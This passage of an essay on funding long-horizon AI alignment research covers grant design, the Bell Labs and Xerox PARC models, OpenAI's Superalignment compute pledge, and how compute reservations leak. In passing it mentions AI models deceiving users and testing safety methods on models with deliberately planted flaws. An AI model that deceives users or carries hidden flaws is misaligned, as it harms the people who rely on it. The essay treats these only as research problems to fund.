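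The HHMI result applies less well to alignment research. HHMI chose scientists with years of strong work, and few alignment researchers have a record that long. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a safety method works. An alignment question may lose its value before a five-year term ends, whereas a good question in biology usually stays open for decades.

Manso's contract has a different problem, because it rewards late success and funders may not be able to tell when safety research has succeeded. If a method stops a future model from deceiving its users, funders will see no deception, but they would also see none if the model had never been inclined to deceive. They can partly get around this by testing methods on models in which other researchers have deliberately planted a flaw. Until such tests closely resemble real failures, though, funders should rely more on tolerating early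 failure and less on large prizes for success.

### Length, notice and tapering

An assessment of any funding promise should start with how much money the funder could not withdraw if it changed its mind tomorrow. Ward's grant had four years left to run, but the funder could have withdrawn almost all of the remaining money.

A workable agreement for a team costing $4 million a year might run for five years, with a funding review after 30 months. If the review is favorable, the funder adds another 30 months to the end of the term. The team then starts every review with 30 months of funding left, so a slow decision can't create a gap. If the review is unfavorable, the team gets six months at full funding and then twelve at half, which costs $4 million instead of the $10 million needed to finish the term.

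The funder has committed only $14 million of the nominal $20 million at the start, and both sides should know that. The review comes earlier than HHMI's because advanced AI may make the research question obsolete. If it clearly has, the same taper should apply.

A team needs roughly eighteen months to find another sponsor. Tham and colleagues cite an estimate that a successful NIH application typically takes 8 to 20 months to produce money. Private funders can move faster, but a team that has just failed a review will need time to persuade them.

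The lemonade experiment suggests that much of the benefit of tapering comes from teams that never use it, because people take more risks when they know a bad result won't ruin them. This is a reason to offer a taper even if a finance chief objects to paying for failure. It can only have this effect if researchers know about it when they choose their project. The taper should protect salaries before equipment, because the payment in the experiment went to the person who had failed.

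The agreement also has to list the permitted reasons for stopping the funding. "Change in priorities" can't be one of them, since it covers everything. The sponsor shouldn't be able to avoid the notice period by closing the scheme that pays for the grant.

### Who reviews, and what counts as progress

A manager who needs to find savings should not choose the reviewers or decide when they meet. For a long-horizon alignment team, a panel might have two specialists who don't favor the team's approach, one who does, and someone from a neighboring field who can tell when all three share an assumption. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the field is small and many qualified people work for competitors or used to work with the team. The panel should therefore declare these ties and publish its reasoning where confidentiality allows.

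The review's verdict has to be binding on the funder. GenderMag's reviewers approved the work every year, but their approval had no effect because the agency could ignore it.

Researchers also need advice more often than every 30 months, and Manso's finding on feedback supports giving it. A short annual review can provide that advice if it has no effect on funding. Once researchers suspect that the annual report affects the budget, they will write it to please the budget holder. It is safest to send the report only to the team. The funder then gets less early warning, which is one reason to have stopping rules as well.

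Progress without results is hard to recognize, and easy measures can mislead, as Google DeepMind found with its autoencoders' scores. Reviewers would do better to ask what the team can now predict. An interpretability team could write down how a model will behave in an untried situation before testing it, then compare its accuracy with that of people who have seen only the model's outputs. Reviewers can also ask which approaches the team has ruled out, and whether outsiders find the evidence convincing.

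A decent record of experiments counts too. In the lemonade game, 82% of people on the forgiving contract carefully tracked their choices and profits, compared with 55% of those on a fixed wage. A team that can't explain why it dropped an idea last year has probably stopped learning from its failures, though good records don't prove that the research is good.

### When a protected team stagnates

The fixed-wage group also best illustrates the risk of protecting a team's funding. Its members lost no pay by exploring, yet they explored less, and less systematically, than the group on the forgiving contract. They also kept varying their recipes late in the game, when there was little left to gain. A research team with guaranteed money and no later review that has consequences can similarly drift toward questions its members enjoy or a method they have spent years learning.

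Rosokha and Younge, in a different paper called *Motivating Innovation*, argue from their own experiments that tolerance for failure is not enough. They suggest that people attempting a breakthrough should feel the urgency of continuing losses along with the potential reward. A team can feel that urgency without any threat to its salaries if it sees each quarter how much of its term and budget it has used, alongside what it has learned.

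Stopping rules cover the more serious cases. Before work starts, the funder and the team write down what would persuade both of them to end it. The list might include a key assumption proving false, another group answering the question, developers abandoning the kind of model under study, or the team missing a named milestone. Agreeing early matters because both sides will have motives later, when a manager short of money can nearly always find a bad result and a team two years into the project can nearly always explain it away.

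Milestones need to be chosen carefully, because stopping a program that misses one can be a mistake. Take again the program that costs 10 a year for five years and has a 20% chance of producing something worth 300. Suppose that 70% of the programs that will eventually fail miss the milestone at the end of year two. If only 20% of eventual successes miss it, a miss lowers the chance of success to about 7%. The expected return is then 20 against a remaining cost of 30, so the funder should stop. If half of eventual successes miss it, the chance of success after a miss is still about 15% and the expected return is 45, so the funder should continue. In this example, stopping after a miss makes sense only if fewer than about three in ten eventual successes would miss the milestone.

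Nobody knows these rates for alignment research. Nelson's point that research takes paths nobody imagined also means a milestone can become irrelevant while the program is going well. For both reasons, a missed milestone should bring the funding review forward, not end the program automatically. The team should be able to replace a milestone only before it falls due and with the panel's consent, and the original wording should stay on file next to the new one. A second miss should normally start the taper. A panel that wants to make an exception should have to explain in writing what it has learned since the first miss.

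## Paying for research from a company's steady revenue

A five-year research agreement needs a source of money that will last all five years. Bell Labs had a lasting source for almost six decades. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, set up Bell Labs in 1925 to do research and development for the whole system. Telephone customers paid for this work through their bills. Bell Labs staff invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system.

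### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

AT&T owned local telephone companies, which it called operating companies, such as New York Telephone. It also owned Western Electric, which made the telephones and switching equipment. The operating companies and Western Electric paid for different parts of Bell Labs.

The operating companies paid AT&T a share of their service revenue. *Western Electric*, an account of the manufacturer, traces their contracts with AT&T to the original licenses for Bell's patents. AT&T spent the money on research and on systems engineering, or planning how the parts of the network should work together. State regulators approved the charge, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), and the operating companies passed it on to customers.

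Western Electric paid the salaries of the people who developed products for it to manufacture, as Thompson explains in *Bell Labs*. It could recover that cost in its prices because its customers rarely bought elsewhere. In 1982 it still supplied 92% of the Bell System's telecommunications equipment, a figure cited in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

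With a research charge of 1%, an operating company that took in $500 million would have owed $5 million, whatever its managers thought of that year's projects. AT&T also had less reason than most companies to cut research in a bad year, because regulators set telephone rates to cover approved costs plus a return on investment. If AT&T had spent less on research, regulators would eventually have lowered the rates to match.

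Most of Bell Labs' money went to development. The labs had over 14,000 employees in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), an account by a former Bell Labs engineer, puts about 6% of them in the Research Area. Research, including some done in the development departments, took about 12% of the budget. In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent about 2.8% of its revenue on research and development, and about 0.3% on research alone, so abolishing research would have saved customers only about 3 cents on a $10 telephone bill.

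Researchers had a lot of freedom within a broad mission. Riordan writes that Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs after the war, wanted research that might improve communications but let his best scientists decide how to pursue it. In 1946 a colleague asked the physicist John Bardeen why the group's attempts to build a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suspected that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field, and he and Walter Brattain got permission to study them. More than a year later they made the chance discovery that led to the transistor.

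Kelly also put development engineers inside Western Electric's factories, so that discoveries would reach the people who could manufacture them. By 1982 about 30% of Bell Labs' staff worked at seven of these plants, according to the trade article *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*.

### The 1956 consent decree

AT&T's monopoly was never legally secure. The government brought an antitrust case in 1949 and settled it in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and enforces. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly and Western Electric. In return, it had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

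Other industries gained a great deal from Bell's inventions. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) used later patent citations to trace what people built on those inventions, and found that this follow-on innovation increased outside telecommunications, according to AcaWiki's summary. Unix later spread through universities while AT&T could not sell it as a product.

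The decree worsened the problem Arrow described, because others could now collect more of the return on AT&T's research. Bell Labs still went on doing basic research for decades, most likely because telephone customers were paying for it. A company that had to earn back its research spending in a competitive market would have responded differently to an order to give its patents away.

### What happened after the 1984 breakup

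The government sued AT&T again in 1974. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and did so on January 1, 1984. The breakup ended the charge that had paid for research. The local companies, now in seven regional groups, paid for their own new laboratory, Bellcore. Bell Labs stayed with AT&T, which had to compete for long-distance customers.

AT&T kept funding research in the first years after the breakup. Its research and development budget grew from about $2 billion at the breakup to about $2.7 billion in 1988, and about 10% of the labs' budget still went to basic research, according to a magazine article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. Noll studied the effects for the National Science Foundation a few years after the breakup and concluded that funding and staffing had held up well. By Noll's count, the former Bell companies together had more researchers in 1997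 than Bell Labs had in 1981.

The kind of research changed sooner than the amount. According to the National Research Council, long-term, unrestricted work at Bell Labs began to decline with the breakup because AT&T now expected competition, lower prices and falling revenue. In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research* (1991), Noll argued that it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay for most of the industry's research. He proposed a national institute funded by a tax on the revenue of all telephone service providers, which would have restored something like the old charge without the monopoly. Research Money's *Boosting long-term telecom research subject of new debate as industry crisis lingers* describes a similar proposal, made during a later slump, for a laboratory of about 1,200 researchers that would receive $300 million a year from an excise tax.

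In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, along with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent Technologies. Lucent gave the labs about 1% of its revenue, a rule the National Research Council thought other large equipment makers might copy. At the end of the decade, MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs is dead, long live Bell Labs* reported a "remarkable resurgence" at the labs.

Then the telecommunications market collapsed, and Lucent planned to shrink its workforce to about half its peak. The number of researchers also fell by about half from 1999, to about 600, Physics Today reported in *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks*. Part of that drop came from the spin-off of Lucent's microelectronics business. The research budget fell to about $115 million from $350 million in the mid-1990s, according to a news article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list. Funding research with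 a fixed share of revenue stops managers from singling it out for cuts, but doesn't protect it when the whole company shrinks.

Tying the laboratory's budget to average revenue over several years would make cuts more gradual. Suppose a company with steady revenue of $20 billion gives its laboratory 1%, or $200 million, and revenue then halves. If the budget is 1% of the current year's revenue, the laboratory loses $100 million immediately. With a five-year average, its budget falls by $20 million a year and takes five years to reach $100 million. Many projects could finish in that time. But in the first bad year the company would be spending 1.8% of its revenue on the laboratory, and the finance chief would have a strong reason to drop the rule.

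Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Bell Labs then closed its materials science group, and only a few scientists were still doing basic physics, according to Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*. Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years there, recalled that for the first 30 the standard was "Do good physics." Later, researchers were expected to help the company, and finally to find topics that outsiders would fund.

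Nokia, the Finnish equipment maker, acquired Bell Labs when it bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016. By the lab's centenary in 2025, Nokia was turning some of its research into start-ups (Heim 2025, *Nokia helped build the mobile world*). In August 2026 Marcus Weldon, a former president of Bell Labs, said he believed Nokia had cut the lab's staff to nearly half the 1,200 it had in his time. Nokia rejected the criticism and told reporters that Bell Labs remained central to its plans for AI and next-generation mobile networks (Fierce Network, *Nokia defends Bell Labs future after ex-chief blasts cuts*). Weldon called a 50% reduction in five years unprecedented (IEEE ComSoc, *After Bell Labs*), but Lucent had earlier halved the number of researchers in about two years.

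The counts below come from several people and cover different sets of laboratories, so they show only the broad direction.

| Date | Who is included | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Bell Labs | about 1,000 |
| 1981 | Bell Labs | 1,200 |
| 1997 | All former Bell companies | about 1,920 |
| 2001 | All former Bell companies | 1,570 |
| About 2001 | Lucent's Bell Labs | about 600 |
| 2013–2021 | Bell Labs under Weldon | about 1,200 |
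| 2026 | Nokia's Bell Labs | about 600 (Weldon's estimate) |

### Whether the monopoly helped innovation

Bell Labs had a strong research record under AT&T's monopoly, but AT&T was often slow to introduce its inventions. In a reply to Riordan, the historian Orville Butler agreed that the monopoly had made basic research affordable, but added that AT&T often spread out the introduction of inventions so that each would earn an adequate return. In the 1950s an AT&T product typically lasted about 20 years. By 1996 competition had cut that to about six months. Butler also saw a drawback in this change, because new products were increasingly small improvements on old ones.

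AT&T sometimes suppressed inventions. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded.

To estimate how much the monopoly had held back innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After AT&T agreed to the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (95% interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The increase came from companies other than Bell, mostly ones that already held patents, and they tried a wider range of approaches.

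Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successors with a prediction based on the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. The successors filed about 24% fewer patents than predicted, but about 16 more a year that ranked in the top 10% by later citations, a rise of 37% on Bell's earlier average. The researchers conclude that the breakup increased innovation overall and did not stop important work at Bell Labs.

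Their evidence is good on inventions but weaker on long-horizon research, because patents record things that somebody could build fairly soon. The study also ends in 1990, when AT&T's budget was still growing and many of the scientists had joined under the old system. Watzinger and Schnitzer point to four Nobel Prizes for work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, but one was for the fractional quantum Hall effect, a discovery in electron physics made in 1982, before the breakup took effect.

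Both findings can be true, since a protected company may do more research with a distant payoff while its hold on the market keeps other people's inventions out. Anyone considering such a company as a sponsor of safety research should worry most about a repeat of AT&T's secrecy over the answering machine. A safety team may find that a popular product is riskier than the company thought, which would give managers the same motive to hide the result, so the team needs a right to publish as well as a budget.

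### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, PARC, in 1970. Headquarters paid for it out of copier profits, so PARC did not have to persuade a product division to fund each project. PARC was also far from Xerox's senior managers, who were in Connecticut, and from many of its copier engineers, who were near Rochester, New York.

PARC's distance from the rest of Xerox helped at first. Gary Starkweather had been working on a laser printer at Xerox's laboratory near Rochester, where managers discouraged the idea. He moved to PARC in 1971 and soon had a working machine. Xerox began selling a laser printer in 1977, and the technology later earned the company billions of dollars.

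In 1973, PARC's researchers also built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse, a graphical screen and a network connection. Xerox made about 2,000 Altos but never sold them as a mass-market product. The commercial version, the Star, came out in 1981 at over $16,000 per workstation. IBM launched a personal computer that same year for about $1,600. By then, Steve Jobs and a group of Apple engineers had toured PARC as part of a deal that let Xerox buy $1 million of Apple shares. Apple developed similar ideas in the Lisa and the Macintosh.

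Both inventions came from the same laboratory and the same funding, but the printer suited Xerox's copier business, which could build it and sell it to existing customers. A personal computer needed different engineers, dealers and prices. PARC had no counterpart to the Bell Labs engineers in Western Electric's factories, and no division at headquarters had been waiting for a computer.

PARC's funding became less secure as well. In 1975 a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Xerox to license its copier patents, and competitors took much of the market. The printer succeeded, but PARC had no claim on the revenue from it. In 2002 Xerox turned the laboratory into a subsidiary that had to find outside customers, and in 2023 it donated PARC to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute.

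### How large companies withdrew from science

Many other companies did much the same. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched more than 4,000 listed American companies to about 450,000 scientific articles by their employees from 1980 to 2006. Among companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s, annual publications fell by about 25% per decade. They fell most steeply in the most influential journals and almost not at all in the least influential. IBM's scientists published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

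Arora and colleagues then estimated how investors valued a company's science, using the share of its market value associated with its stock of publications after accounting for patents and other assets. At companies with established research programs, one publication was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the 1980s and $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. The value of publications fell similarly when measured by the prices companies paid to acquire other firms. Patents kept their value by both measures.

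Patents cited scientific papers more often than before, and the papers they cited were no older. Arora and colleagues infer that companies still used science but gained less from doing it themselves. Universities and start-ups had become easier to buy from, companies had narrowed their range of businesses, and competition had grown. The study does not establish how much each change mattered. It also can't entirely rule out that companies kept doing research but stopped publishing it, although the lower acquisition prices count against that.

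AI developers can rely less on buying alignment research from outside than IBM could on buying its research. A drug company that closes a laboratory can buy a promising compound from a start-up. An AI developer can hire or acquire an interpretability start-up too, but outsiders often lack access to the newest models, so some of the research may not exist unless a developer does it. Publication counts would be a poor measure of whether developers are doing this research, since they have strong competitive reasons to keep results private.

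### Meta's FAIR laboratory

Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun and funded it with advertising revenue. FAIR's researchers published freely and released tools that much of the field adopted, including PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

In mid-2025 Meta placed FAIR in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. That October Meta cut about 600 of the division's jobs, across FAIR, the AI product teams and the infrastructure group. It spared a newly recruited team building its next large models. Wang told staff that a smaller organization would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. In November LeCun announced plans to leave and start a company.

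Meta cut researchers' jobs at FAIR during a boom, unlike Lucent, which cut researchers because its business was collapsing. Meta's revenue for July to September 2025 was $51.2 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. The FAIR cuts came four months after a reorganization put the researchers under a manager with a different goal. FAIR had no equivalent of the contracts that obliged the operating companies to pay for Bell Labs' research, a charge that regulators had approved.

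### Which of these conditions AI companies share

Some AI developers belong to companies that could easily afford a charge like the Bell System's. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, would spend more than $1 billion a year on research if it set aside 0.3% of its revenue. That would be less than 1% of its planned capital spending for 2026, which IEEE ComSoc puts at $175–185 billion.

Yet this capital spending is also a reason for caution. According to IEEE ComSoc, it takes up about 46–47% of revenue at Alphabet and Microsoft and 54% at Meta. The largest cloud companies covered about 9% of their capital spending with new borrowing in fiscal 2024, and about 32% by mid-2026. If AI revenue disappoints, managers will still have to service the debt, and research will again be one of the few costs they can cut quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business like search or advertising to support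 them and have paid for much of their growth with investors' money. Fast growth makes it easy for them to fund research generously now, as it did for Lucent in the late 1990s.

No AI developer is protected from rivals as AT&T was. Several companies sell models that do similar work, and customers can switch between them. Google comes closest, because its search business has long paid for AI research. But in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which leaves that revenue open to legal challenge, as AT&T's was. No regulator guarantees that an AI company can recover research costs from its customers.

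Developers could get some of the same effect by funding research jointly. If every developer owed the same share of revenue for alignment research, none would gain an advantage by cutting that funding. Butler describes how microchip companies jointly fund university research that helps the whole industry. All members can use the results without paying royalties, and the universities can sell them to outsiders. But members can still leave. Bellcore's seven owners agreed to fund most of the research they needed there for an initial period of about five to seven years. They later sold the laboratory, which had to change direction to find new customers. A joint fund therefore needs a rule about what a member owes when it leaves.

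AI companies are in some ways better placed than AT&T to use the results of their research. Nelson wrote in 1959 that a company with a broad technological base can use research wherever it leads. An AI company may build dozens of products on one general-purpose model, so a discovery about how that model works could improve all of them. Research on dangers that only later models will pose is in a weaker position, closer to the Alto's. The team that would apply the results may not exist yet, and nobody running a current product has a reason to defend the budget.

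A safety team can judge how secure its funding is by asking which group in the company would use its results, and whether that group's head would say so in a budget meeting. If there is no such group, the company could follow Kelly and place a few of the team's engineers with the people who train the next model. Urgent requests from those people could gradually crowd out the research, though.

Bell Labs protected its research money by charging research to one payer and development to another. Western Electric paid for the development it wanted, so a factory in a hurry could not simply draw on the research money. An AI company could do the same without a monopoly by billing product teams for the engineering help they request and funding long-horizon research from a central charge on revenue. But no outside regulator or binding contract would keep the charge in place, and the chief executive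 could abolish it at the next budget round.

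## Reserving money and computing power inside a company

A company that won't adopt a permanent charge on revenue can still reserve a stated amount of money or compute for a research program. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the compute it then had to solving superintelligence alignment. The work was to be done mainly by its new Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

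### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, had four years to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote to this work a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

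Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, that OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter and that the team's share never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some work, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

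Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team had to argue for compute that the company had publicly promised.

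Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). It said the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that gave much more weight to testing models under development than to theories about later ones.

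Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the request for comment. Leike publicly confirmed the shortage but gave no figures, and Kahn does not report the team's exact share. The evidence that OpenAI refused the team compute is therefore strong, but the size of the shortfall is harder to determine, partly because OpenAI never defined what it had promised.

### What 20% could mean

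According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. The company's growth makes these differences much larger. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and triples that amount every year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
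|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 units in all, 5 a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units in all, split 1, 1, 2 and 16 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 20 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge gives the team 40 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" rules out the most generous reading, but a reader could easily miss that. The South China Morning Post, for example, dropped the words "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years".

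If OpenAI meant 5 units a year, it could have given the team far less than 20% in the first year without breaking its promise. If most of the compute was due in year four, OpenAI could have closed the team after ten months, delivered almost nothing, and still been on schedule. A program should refuse a back-loaded promise for that reason alone.

Tripling is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity equaled 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 5% of the total in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that, as of November 2026, compute spending was still growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

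### What companies have disclosed or pledged since

No leading developer seems to have made a similar pledge since. Outsiders can't easily check what companies do without such a pledge because, as Epoch AI notes, companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that developers should make public. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It cautioned that this share doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported.

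That caution is reasonable, but the figure is also limited because it covers only one week and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Nor does it commit Anthropic to keeping the share at that level, so the company could halve it next month. Anthropic does plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Even so, 6% is a larger share than OpenAI's pledge might have produced. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its 2023 capacity every year, the reserve would have been about 2.4% of its research compute in 2025. The comparison is rough because the companies may define safety work differently, but it shows that a large percentage of an outdated total can be a small share of current compute.

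In October 2026, Anthropic made a different kind of pledge, promising at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The plan needed shareholders' approval. If the board agrees, the fund could also receive another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's valuation above a set baseline (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund*). The fund might one day pay for long-horizon research, but the pledge doesn't set aside a research budget or give any team a claim on the company's chips.

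### The UK's protected science budget

A funder can keep a promise and still leave researchers with less money. In October 2010, while cutting public spending heavily, the British government promised to ring-fence the science budget and hold it at £4.6 billion a year for four years.

The ring-fence held. The minister's statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2010), allocated £4,575.9 million for each of the four years. Cost overruns at the department in charge later seemed to threaten it, but the government kept the cash budget level for a fifth year, according to Times Higher Education's *Research councils to double capital funding* (2014). Scientists had feared cuts of 20% or 30%.

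But the government had also changed what "science budget" meant. The old definition included the buildings and equipment that the research councils, the main public funders of research projects, paid for. The new one left out all such capital spending and brought in research funding for English universities. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a membership organization that lobbies for research, worked out the effect in CaSE's *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering* (2011). These were the plans at the time:

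| Budget | 2010–11 | 2014–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced science budget, in cash | £4,576m | £4,576m | 0% |
| The same, after forecast inflation | £4,576m | about £3,917m | −14.4% |
| Science budget by the old definition, in cash | £4,124m | £3,628m | −12.0% |
| Research capital, outside the ring-fence | £873m | £517m | −41% |
| Environment department's own research | £210m | £167m | −20% |

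The inflation estimate comes from CaSE's *Spending Review 2010* (2011), which used official forecasts. The Treasury had put the real cut at just under 10%, according to the BBC's *Q&A*. Jump (2010) reported in *Research intelligence* that David Willetts, the science minister, called it a "reasonable challenge" for researchers to make up the difference through efficiency savings. Researchers were on course to make the savings expected of them, but CaSE (2015) calculated that by March 2016 the ring-fenced budget would have fallen a total of £1 billion short of keeping up with inflation.

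One-off announcements restored nearly all the money from the planned capital cut, leaving an expected shortfall of £41 million after inflation. CaSE's main complaint by then was that nobody could plan new facilities around funding that changed without warning. A long-horizon program would have the same trouble if managers withdrew its compute in spring and restored it in autumn.

The government also moved a cost from the capital budget into the ring-fence. Partly because of this, the research councils' subscriptions to shared facilities abroad rose by about £54 million over the period, while their protected budget rose by only about £50 million. Funding for everything else the councils paid for therefore fell slightly, even before inflation.

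In 2016 the Business Secretary assured MPs that no more organizations, programs or spending lines would be added to the ring-fenced budget, according to Parallel Parliament (2016). A later total could still be misleading. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *The Allocation of Science and Research Funding 2016/17 to 2019/20* lists about £1.45 billion over four years for the Global Challenges Research Fund and the Newton Fund, which had their own purposes, so other researchers could not count on that money.

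The government also withdrew research support from outside the science budget. It largely abolished England's Regional Development Agencies, which had spent £440 million on research and development in 2007–08. Their replacement had about £400 million a year for all purposes.

### How a company's reservation can leak

A company can shrink a reservation in the same ways. The easiest is to relabel product work as safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring added 20% to the compute used for all of a company's other work, it would make up about 17% of the total (20 units out of 120). By counting that monitoring as safety work, the company could almost meet a 20% safety pledge without running any long-horizon experiments.

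Relabeling can also happen gradually. Suppose a company reserves 20 units for safety research and later counts 12 units of product monitoring toward the total. Its reports still show 20 units, but only 8 are left for the research. The monitoring may well be necessary, but the company would have had to pay for it anyway.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to catch some of this. Companies would log every computing job with its owner and purpose, sort the jobs into categories, and publish a report of the totals about every two weeks. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not improve its models' capabilities, with projects that use more compute more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the report. The proposal counts monitoring for misuse separately from research, which would expose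 the relabeling in the example.

Their purpose is to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. That rule would exclude a lot of alignment research. To protect a long-horizon program, it makes more sense to exclude from the reservation any work that a product team would have paid for or that the company needed for a release.

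An auditor should also count the chip-hours that the program's own researchers received. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even when a company is trying to cheat, but an error equal to 6% of research compute would be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported. Counting one program's chip-hours is also a much smaller job than classifying everything the company does.

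Managers can also withdraw other support. A team might get 10 units of compute from the regular budget and another 6 by asking for spare chips. If the company reserves 12 units for the team but then turns down all its extra requests, the team loses a quarter of its compute, even though the company can present the reservation as a new commitment to safety.

A fixed dollar budget supports fewer researchers as pay rises, and a fixed number of chip-hours supports less research on the newest models as those models grow. If an experiment on the latest model needs three times as much compute each year, 20 units of compute in year four support only as many experiments as about 0.7 units did in year one. Teams that can answer their question on small models are less affected.

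### The managers' case against fixed shares

Nobody knows what share of its resources a company should reserve for safety research. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its 25% figure partly on nuclear power plants, which often spend 20–30% of their capital costs on safety. There is no particular reason why AI research should need the same proportion. The useful amount depends on the experiments available, and that can change within months.

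A share of compute can also be more than a team can use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. A fifth of that would have been $1 billion, or $40 million for each of the Superalignment team's roughly 25 members. If they had used only 60% of it, $400 million of chip time would have gone unused unless someone else could borrow it. Such waste was less likely for this team than its size suggests, because it planned to hand much of the research to AI systems that would need large amounts of compute, but the problem applies to most small research groups.

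Managers also argue that safety researchers do better work alongside the people building models. Altman and Brockman wanted "a very tight feedback loop" between the two. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in moving the Superalignment researchers into the main research group, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A company can move safety researchers in with model builders and still keep computing power reserved for their work.

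The most general objection is that a company should not commit resources to safety research before it knows how well that research works. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests this objection in an economic model in which a company divides its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. Committing a constant share of compute to safety research early on did almost as well as waiting, unless safety research also made the company's AI models more capable.

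Alignment work often makes a better product, so the exception could be important. Gan also measures cost as a regulator would when trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose, and a finance chief would count it differently. The result still weakens the claim that early commitment is reckless in itself. The managers' other objections are mainly reasons to keep the share modest, attach it to a particular program, and let other teams use whatever the program can't.

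### What a reservation should specify

The figures below are examples for a company drafting a five-year reservation.

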